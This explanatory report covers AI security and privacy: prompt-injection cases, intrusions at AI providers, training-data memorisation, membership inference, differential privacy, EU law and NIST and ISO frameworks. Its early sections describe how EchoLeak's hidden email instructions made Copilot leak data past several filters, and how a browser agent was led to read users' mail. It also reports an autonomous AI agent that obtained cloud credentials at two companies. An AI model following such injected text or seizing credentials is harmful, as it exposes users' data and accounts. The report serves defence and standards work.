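A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on in one prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into this text to divert the model from its intended use. In a direct attack, the attacker needs only ordinary access and types the instructions as a user, for instance to make a chatbot ignore its developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page. An indirect attacker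 doesn't need an account, and the victim is usually the person using the system.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analysed an indirect attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that one email from an outsider, containing hidden instructions, could make Copilot leak confidential information. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the instructions. Copilot's answer then caused the employee's software to send the information to the attacker.

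Microsoft had several defences, including a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers and a list of websites that the software could contact. The researchers got around all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published its findings. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

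Criminals have since tried indirect injection on the open web. The security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

### Why the usual remedy fails

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field of a web form, such as the surname field, and badly written software runs it. Programmers prevent this by having the software send its own command and the surname to the database separately. The database then treats anything in the surname field as a surname.

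This remedy isn't available for current language models, according to David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A developer can mark a referral letter as data, but the marking is just more text in the prompt. Training can make the model more likely to respect the marking but can't guarantee that it always will.

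A filter that blocks suspicious text also helps less than its success rate suggests, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious letters and an attacker sends 500 different versions. If each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

However, the attacker would need about 100 attempts on average, and a hospital that watched for failures could block the sender before then. David C recommends this kind of monitoring, along with making attacks harder, but warns against products that promise to stop prompt injection. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

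### Why an agent's permissions set the size of the damage

David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. If developers can't prevent a model from being confused, they have to limit its authority. He advises them to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

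Suppose a hospital's agent reads referral letters. If it can open only the record of the patient named in the letter, a malicious letter exposes one patient's record. If it uses an account that can open all 200,000 records, the same letter could expose all of them, even though the model is no easier to fool.

The combination of an agent's permissions also matters. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An agent that can't communicate externally might still damage the data, but it couldn't send it to anyone.

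It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a given permission. Copilot could not send emails by itself, for example, but the EchoLeak data still left through the software that displayed its answers. A developer listing an agent's permissions therefore has to include whatever other programs do automatically with the agent's output.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, that the security firm Manifold Security described in July 2026. Another extension in the user's browser could fake a click and make the agent read the user's emails, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, but as critical if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

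David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A patient can't book their own operation, so an agent shouldn't be able to book one while it reads the patient's letter. The rule would prevent a lot of damage, but it would also make agents less useful, because many people want them precisely to act on incoming messages.

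Limiting permissions also doesn't prevent every harm. Even without tools, the triage software could hurt a patient if a hidden instruction changed its ranking and a nurse relied on that ranking.

On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102, which builds on the AI 100-2 series, according to the page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and the draft has a new index just for these attacks. In the 2025 edition, agents were one topic among several under generative AI. A separate index should make it easier for a contract or test plan to name a specific attack on an agent. The taxonomy doesn't require anyone to defend against these attacks, since NIST intends it to inform other standards and guides. NIST is taking comments until December 18, so the text may change.

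### Ordinary intrusion

An attacker who has a stolen password or knows of a flaw in a server can read, change or delete whatever the account or server gives them access to, and may not need to trick a model to do it.

Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into accounts. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines, moved from there to the machines, and gained access to datasets and customers' payment history.

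The break-ins also affected people who may never have heard of Fireworks. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to run models and analyse how its customers used AI. Arghire reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. A firm that had checked only Notion's own security would have missed this risk.

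To find out where text goes after people give it to AI services, researchers at the security company Dragos submitted about two million prompts between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy login details for Amazon's cloud. If anyone visited the addresses or used the login details, the text had leaked. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders did both. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, unauthorised access to prompts by companies that sell through AI marketplaces, and poor handling of data.

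The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which attackers stole prompts from three companies that host models. OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, dropped all three. It also stopped listing 125 connections as suitable for customers who want hosts to keep none of their data. A host's promise not to keep data offers limited protection if an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive.

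Some intruders want computing time instead of data. In "LLMjacking", they use stolen credentials to run language models at someone else's expense. Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, according to Greig. If a thief used up a hospital's usage allowance this way, its triage software could stop working, which could endanger patients.

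Connecting an AI assistant to other services gives attackers new ways to break in. The German web host Mittwald had set up a server that let customers connect their assistants to their accounts. Attackers exploited a flaw in the server, compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days, as Martin reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (2026). Mittwald suspected that the attackers had used AI because some steps were only seconds apart, but an ordinary script can work that fast too.

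The AI search company Perplexity identified an attacker as an autonomous AI agent. It blocked the agent's attempt to get credentials for the company's cloud account, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

### Which attacks are new?

Every one of these attacks has a relative in older software:

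| Attack on AI | Older relative | What is different with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with a database | Deleting the false entry doesn't undo what the model learned |
| Poisoned components | Malicious software updates | Experts can read a program's code but can't yet reliably read a model's weights |
| Evasion | Disguising spam to pass a filter | The attacker can calculate tiny changes that people don't notice |
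| Model extraction | Reverse engineering | Answers alone can be enough to make a copy |
| Prompt injection | SQL injection | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data |
| Intrusion | The same attack | Prompts, models and computing time are new things to steal |

Attacks on AI systems overlap enough with conventional attacks that *ISO/IEC 27090*, an international standard on threats to AI systems from October 2026, has an annex on AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Reddy and Gujral also matched each step of the EchoLeak attack to safeguards in NIST's security catalogue for information systems of all kinds.

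But a matching safeguard may only limit the damage. After an ordinary break-in, a company can close that route by cancelling the stolen password and repairing the faulty code. After a prompt injection, it can take away some of the agent's permissions, but the model will remain vulnerable to the next well-written malicious prompt. Evasion and poisoning are similar, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

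Most of the known victims in these cases were hit by older kinds of attack. Fireworks, Mittwald and the users of Cursor's marketplace were all harmed by intrusion or tampered software, while EchoLeak and the fake click in Chrome were researchers' demonstrations. This is a reason for AI companies to secure passwords, updates and suppliers first. But the pattern may also reflect which attacks people notice. A stolen password can leave a suspicious login in the records, whereas an employee whose files leaked through EchoLeak might have seen at most a broken image.

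## How do AI systems expose personal data, and what can a standard require?

AI systems can expose personal data in four ways. A model can reproduce or reveal its training data, stored conversations and logs can leak, an agent can pass on information it was allowed to read, and a system can infer facts about people that nobody disclosed. Ordinary security protects logs fairly well because they are ordinary files. It offers much less protection against a model that has learned too much about someone, or a user who misuses a record they have permission to see.

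### What models memorise

Training sometimes stores particular passages in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines this as memorisation, and calls it extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce the passage. According to the paper, the usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50. If a hospital trained a model on its letters, someone who knew how a patient's letter began might get the model to finish it with the diagnosis.

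*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. These are averages for particular models and procedures, so they don't show how likely it is that a model has memorised a particular patient's letter. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found extraction becomes more common as models get larger and as text is repeated in the training data. But attackers who could only send queries have extracted hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones, and others got around the safeguards of commercial systems to do so.

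Testing each passage only once can miss much of the text a model can reproduce. If a model completes a patient's letter correctly in 1% of attempts, one attempt will probably fail, but 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests for memorisation can also give false positives. A capable model can repeat text from the prompt, or predict a standard phrase, without having been trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same procedure on comparable text that was not in the training data. If the model reproduces both kinds of text equally often, the test has not shown memorisation.

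### Can an attacker tell whose record was used?

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, since the attacker already has the record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text slightly better if they were trained on it. But some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. In a stronger attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

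Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training set a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for membership inference attacks on large language models. They treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members of the training data and newer text as non-members. One such benchmark, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after January 1, 2023. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), a simple classifier based only on which words appeared could separate the two groups. An attack could therefore score well by detecting an article's age rather than whether the model was trained on it.

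Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether membership inference had done poorly in fairer comparisons because the attacks were weak. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each main attack. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, only modestly better than guessing (0.5). Few real attackers could afford to train the reference models this attack needs.

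Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *OLMo-Detect*, using larger models and attacks that need less compute. They tried 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters, and matched members with non-members on three characteristics. The best AUC was 0.68. When they used members that didn't match the non-members, some scores moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between 0.68 and guessing. A provider could therefore make its model look safe or unsafe by choosing the comparison text.

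*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports more success. Its new attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUC of 0.774 on Asclepius, a medical dataset. An older attack was better at avoiding false positives, identifying 12.2% of members while misclassifying only 1% of non-members.

The evidence favours the sceptics for an ordinary web page that a huge model was trained on once. It is less reassuring for a hospital that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand letters. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC of their membership inference attack rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to membership inference and whether they could extract it, so a model that passes one of these tests may fail the other.

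A whole dataset is also much easier to detect than a single record, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. Suppose training shifts each record's score by a tenth of the normal spread between records. That shift is too small to detect in one record, but if the scores are independent, the average over 2,500 records moves by five standard errors, which would be strong evidence that someone had used the clinic's archive.

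In model inversion, an attacker tries to use a model's outputs to reconstruct part of a record they don't have. For example, someone who knows a patient's age, weight and drug dose could test each possible value of a genetic marker to see which best fits the model's prediction for that patient. With a face recognition model, an attacker can adjust an image until the model is confident that it shows a particular person, though the result may be only a rough likeness. If an inversion works equally well for people outside the training data, it reveals a general pattern rather than a memorised record.

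### Logs, agents and inferences

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a form. The Fireworks break-in exposed some of the chat transcripts of Notion's customers without anyone having to extract data from a model. The obvious protections are to store less chat data, delete it sooner and limit who can read it, although investigators need some logs after an incident. A tester can check deletion by planting a distinctive conversation and searching for it after the deletion deadline, including in backups and at suppliers.

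An AI agent can disclose personal data without being attacked or exceeding its permissions. Suppose a hospital's agent is allowed to read patient records and send letters. It writes to a patient's employer to confirm that she was absent for treatment, and mentions that the treatment was for depression. An attacker could cause the same disclosure through prompt injection. The hospital needs a rule about which information the agent may send to which recipient, as well as a rule about which records it may open.

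A tester can also check whether the agent discloses diagnoses in its letters. If none of 300 varied letters discloses one, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no disclosures in 300 letters only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to letters like those in the test. A hospital that sends 100,000 letters a year would need a far larger test, or a check on every letter.

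Inferences are harder to control because the sensitive fact may not be in any record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company removes the names from location data collected by an app. One track shows a user in the same residential building every night and the same office every working day, which reveals the user's home and workplace.

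An inference can do harm even when it is often wrong. The vendor in the earlier example looks for pregnant patients to send them advertisements. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 women are pregnant, and that a pattern of prescriptions and cancelled X-rays appears in 60% of the pregnant women and 2% of the others. The vendor will flag about 12 pregnant women and 20 who aren't. Only 38% of its guesses are right, but all 32 women may get advertisements that their families see.

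### Differential privacy

Tests of extraction and membership inference show only how well known attacks work. Differential privacy instead limits how much any attack can learn from one person's record. Let M be a training procedure that uses some randomness, D a dataset that includes Alice's record, and D′ the same dataset without it. The procedure is differentially private if, for any such pair of datasets and any set S of possible results:

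P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including Alice's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, each result would be just as likely without Alice's record as with it, so the model could learn nothing from her.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. An attacker looks at the trained model and decides whether to say that Alice was in the data. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would say yes. If Alice was in the data, the chance of a yes is P[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate. If she wasn't, it is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Therefore:

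true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 7.4% of members, if δ is negligible. If the attacker checks 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, they would expect to identify at most about 7 members and wrongly flag about 9 others, so most of the people they flagged would not have been in the data.

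For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which says nothing. Swapping D and D′ and looking at the cases where the attacker says no gives a second limit, but it is 99.97%. The table shows the lower of the two limits for an attacker who makes few false accusations and for one who makes hardly any:

| ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | Most members found at 0.001% false positives |
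|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% |

In theory, a model with ε = 8 therefore has almost no protection against the first attacker, though it still has some against the second. In practice it may resist every known attack, because the formula describes the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the other records and has the model's weights. Covering the worst case makes the guarantee valuable, since better attacks can't break it, but it also means that the 99.97% figure is not a forecast.

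### What private training costs

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy limits how much each example can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any one example but also makes learning less efficient. Google used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy:

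| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimated that VaultGemma, their privately trained model, was roughly five years behind ordinary models. Its score on TriviaQA was less than a third of Gemma 3's, perhaps because obscure facts appear in few documents and private training limits what the model can learn from each. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because VaultGemma also used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

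The researchers tested about a million training passages with the 50-token method and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. They detected some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model.

The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people, so it weakens if a patient's details appear in several sequences. Under differential privacy, the limit for k records together is up to k times ε, so details that appear in four sequences have a guarantee of only ε = 8. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the details might also appear in many other documents.

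Developers can save money by using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. For example, a hospital could fine-tune an existing model on patient letters with differential privacy, which would protect those letters. But the model would still contain anything it had memorised in its original training. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Vendors have an incentive to blur these distinctions. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that promises it will be impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. To help buyers judge such promises, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, SP 800-226, March 2025). The guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics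 into practice.

The VaultGemma case shows why knowing ε isn't enough. A buyer should also ask what δ is, whether the guarantee protects a person, a document or part of a document, and which stages of training it covers. The guarantee could still be worthless if the code that adds the noise has a mistake, or if the developer leaves the original records on an open server. These guidelines are for evaluation, so they don't specify which ε a hospital should accept for patient records.

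### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data regardless of the technology used to process it. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must build in measures that implement principles such as data minimisation. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each purpose. Article 32 requires controllers and processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, to provide security appropriate to the risk and regularly test whether their measures work.

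Both articles let organisations take the state of the art and the cost into account. Neither sets a numerical threshold, such as a value for ε or an extraction rate, so a hospital and its regulator could disagree about what is enough. A technical standard could help by stating what a competent organisation should measure. Article 25 also doesn't bind a company that makes a tool but processes no personal data. The GDPR only encourages such producers to consider data protection, so the hospital has to require data protection in the contract.

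If a trained model itself counts as personal data, anyone who stores or runs it may have duties under the GDPR, which does not cover anonymous data. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and should decide case by case. A developer that claims anonymity has to show that, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not.

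Authorities should consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can query. A filter that removes names from a chatbot's answers makes queries less likely to reveal them, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights and can run the model without it.

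The EDPB gives differential privacy as an example of a technique that authorities should look for. It also lists attacks that developers could test their models against, including membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the protections work, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability. The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant", so nobody can say in general whether ε = 2 would satisfy it.

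The 2026 draft guidelines get closer to a technical test. To check whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data, one can produce the supposedly anonymous data twice, once with their records and once without. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from general patterns and does not make the data personal. Differential privacy makes the same comparison and limits how much the results may differ.

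The EDPB also says an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person, but that the attacker must be confident enough to tell whose data they got right. This suggests authorities should ask how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.55 averages over everyone and could hide a few people whom an attacker can identify with near certainty. The guidelines were open for consultation until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the text may change.

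The GDPR may also change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would explicitly let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without people's consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use has been legally disputed (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation". The member states rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027. The change would affect who may train on personal data, but making training lawful does not limit how much a model can leak.

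### What the privacy standards add

ISO/IEC 27701 is a management-system standard for privacy. ISO (2025) published the current edition in October 2025. *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, from the certification body DNV, says that an organisation can now adopt the standard without also adopting ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard it used to extend, and that the new edition is clearer about personal data in AI. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a vendor can earn the certificate without an auditor testing its model.

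The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting *prEN 17926*, which refines ISO/IEC 27701 and could support certification of particular processing operations as well as of the management system. An assessor could then look at how the vendor trains its triage model on patient records, for example. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard in July 2027.

Organisations can find specific safeguards in ISO/IEC 29151, a catalogue of controls for personal data based on the security controls in ISO/IEC 27002. ISO (2026) lists a new edition from this year.

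The NIST Privacy Framework is voluntary and has no certification. In April 2025, NIST released a draft of version 1.1 with a new section on AI. The risks it names include accidentally exposing personal data used in training, according to Mondaq's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025). NIST had planned to finish version 1.1 that year, but Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* reported that it was still a draft on November 5, 2026.

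ISO/IEC 27091 will be the international standard on privacy in AI systems. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval, the last step before publication, on July 13, 2026. The standard will give organisations guidance on finding and treating privacy risks throughout an AI system's life, but it sets no requirements, so a vendor can claim to follow it without meeting any particular limit on extraction or membership inference.

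### What can be tested

A standard could require much more measurement than these documents do:

| Possible requirement | How to check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely reproduces training text | Repeated extraction attempts, with unseen text for comparison | Better attacks, and passages nobody tried |
| Attackers cannot tell who was in the data | Members found at a fixed, low false-positive rate | Stronger attacks, and people the test left out |
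| Training has a stated ε and δ | Check the proof and the code | Other routes, such as logs |
| The provider deletes logs on time | Plant a record and search for it later | Copies in places nobody searched |
| An agent tells recipients only what they need | Plant details and inspect outgoing messages | Situations unlike the test |
| The organisation uses data only for stated purposes | Audit contracts, records and staff decisions | Uses that nobody recorded |

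For the first two, a standard should also specify the comparison data, since OLMo-Detect showed how much that choice affects the score. A test can disprove a claim of differential privacy but can't prove one, because an attack that finds no members may just be weak. The attack on Llama found 12.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If the comparison was fair and δ was negligible, that result would rule out any ε below ln(12.2), or about 2.5.

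Requirements about the purpose of data use mostly cover the vendor's process. An auditor can check whether the vendor wrote down why it needs patient records, assessed the risks to patients and trained its staff. These steps make misuse less likely, and a missing document is easy to spot, but an auditor can't tell from even an excellent risk assessment whether the model leaks patient data.

Security controls alone can't ensure that data is used properly, because most of them restrict who gets access, and the vendor that searches for pregnant patients already has it. To stop this, the hospital would have to write into the contract what the vendor may use the records for, keep the advertising team away from them, and have someone review unusual queries.

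Even with these limits, a system can infer personal information about someone, because it may need only data that everyone agrees it should have. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this either, because a model that learns from other patients which prescriptions suggest pregnancy can apply the pattern to a woman who was never in its training data. The EDPB treats such a conclusion as personal data about her even when the data behind the pattern are anonymous, so the GDPR can still restrict what the vendor does with it.

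A standard could require providers to test which sensitive facts their system can predict, and how much better than chance its predictions are. For the triage software, a tester could compare outputs for pregnant and non-pregnant patients who are otherwise similar. There may be a good medical reason for the outputs to differ, so the provider would then have to justify who sees the result and what they may use it for.

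## Which parts of existing security frameworks carry over to AI?

Most of an organisation's existing security work still applies when it adopts AI, because AI systems run on ordinary servers, accounts and networks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published an early version of this argument in March 2023. Its report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) said that "in essence, AI is software", so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could reduce some of its risks if organisations had guidance on how to apply them.

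ENISA also found gaps in existing standards, which did not seem to cover how to trace the origins of data and model components or how to measure robustness. Some defences were still research topics and perhaps too immature to standardise fully. Since then, standards bodies have started writing the guidance that ENISA wanted. Companies have also begun to use agents that read strangers' messages and act on them, which are a harder test of the idea that AI is software.

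### What each kind of framework supplies

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI agent that reads patients' messages, looks things up in their records and books appointments. A vendor built the agent on another company's language model.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from 2024, would give the hospital a process for managing the risk. It groups the results an organisation should aim for under six functions:

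- Govern: decide who answers for the assistant and how much risk the hospital will accept.
- Identify: list the systems, data and suppliers the assistant depends on, and what could go wrong with them.
- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as limits on which records it can open.
- Detect: watch for signs of an attack.
- Respond: contain an attack, for instance by cutting off the assistant's access to the calendar.
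- Recover: restore wrongly cancelled appointments and get the service running again.

These functions carry over to AI unchanged because they don't depend on any particular technology. For the same reason, they help little with weaknesses specific to AI. For example, a hospital could work through all six without considering that a patient's message might contain instructions for the model.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements, each with a code. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, the rule that every person and program gets only the access it needs. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST also publishes baselines, starter sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and other organisations may.

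ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for a management system that an outside auditor can certify. The organisation assesses its information risks, chooses controls, explains why it included or left out each control on the standard's list, and keeps reviewing the results. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so one team can run both systems together. It also requires the organisation to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. A certificate under either standard covers only the activities in its stated scope, so the hospital should check that the vendor's certificate includes the team that builds the assistant.

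NIST's Secure Software Development Framework has a 2024 companion for generative AI, SP 800-218A. According to NIST, the companion identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and describes good practices for securing them. A company that already controls who can change its source code might, for example, extend those controls to its model weights and training data.

Supply-chain practice also needs extending. The software inventories that US law requires for medical devices list programs and libraries. An inventory for the assistant should also name the underlying model and its version, the datasets the vendor used for fine-tuning, and any installed skills. Otherwise, when someone discovers a poisoned dataset or skill, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant is affected.

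A publisher can sign a model with a secret digital key. A hospital that uses the model can then check the signature, which won't match if anyone has changed even one weight. This works as well for models as for other software. But a valid signature is no evidence that the model is safe, because it shows only who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. A model trained on poisoned data before it was signed will still pass the check.

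Vulnerability disclosure is an agreed way for outsiders to report a flaw so the vendor can fix it before the details become public. It worked for EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed a month before the researchers published. When the flaw is in the model itself, it is harder to agree on what counts as proof. A conventional report lists steps that reliably trigger the flaw, but a model might obey a malicious message in only 3 attempts out of 50. A useful report would give the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate. It may also be unclear who should fix the problem, since the hospital wrote the assistant's instructions, the vendor connected it to the calendar, and another company trained the model.

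### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST uses "community profiles" to apply the Cybersecurity Framework to the shared needs of a group. It already had profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, and on December 16, 2025, it released a preliminary draft of one for AI. NIST says more than 6,500 people had joined the community that contributed to the draft.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides AI cybersecurity into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as picking out real threats from many alerts. "Thwart" covers withstanding AI-assisted attacks, which can be faster and require less skill.

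The hospital's assistant falls under Secure. Thwart would matter even to a hospital that used no AI, because its staff could still receive convincing fake emails written by a model. The areas also depend on each other. An attacker who took over an AI tool that sorts security alerts, for instance, could use it to hide the attack.

For each focus area, the draft proposes which of the framework's outcomes to prioritise and lists AI-specific considerations. Megas and colleagues assume the organisation already has a security programme and don't intend the profile to replace existing frameworks, which is close to what ENISA recommended. However, Megas and colleagues warn that AI weaknesses tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent to the model or its training data, which can make them difficult to mitigate even once found.

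The profile covers only cybersecurity, but it leaves "AI" undefined so that it can apply to everything from search engines to agents and stay useful for longer.

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) summarizes a January 2026 workshop discussion of the need for consistent terms, the profile's stability over time and ideas for more specific guidance. Stability and specific guidance are hard to combine, because detailed advice on today's agents would help the hospital more than general advice on AI but would go out of date sooner.

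NIST planned to follow this early draft with an "initial public draft" in 2026 and held three more working sessions in April and May. The project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because of the executive order on "super intelligence", still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no newer draft.

### Control overlays for AI

The profile helps an organisation set priorities, and NIST's control overlays are meant to help turn those priorities into safeguards. NIST explains that an overlay's writers select controls from SP 800-53, modify them for a particular kind of system, fill in some of the values the controls leave blank, and add guidance.

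NIST proposed the overlays in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It renamed them on October 20, 2026, and they are now COSIS, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. There are five use cases, which NIST (2026) plans to cover in a series of reports, in this order:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
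| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents (two use cases: one agent, and several together) |

The hospital's assistant falls under the last report. ExecutiveGov's description of the 2025 concept paper mentions a similar case, an office assistant that creates calendar entries. The hospital could also use the generative AI report, because NIST designed the overlays to work together.

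NIST's overlays are behind schedule. DHInsights reported that NIST expected to publish the first draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST released only an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and planned the first two drafts for the quarter ending in June. By October 20, the project page still listed just the concept paper and the outline. NIST aims to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

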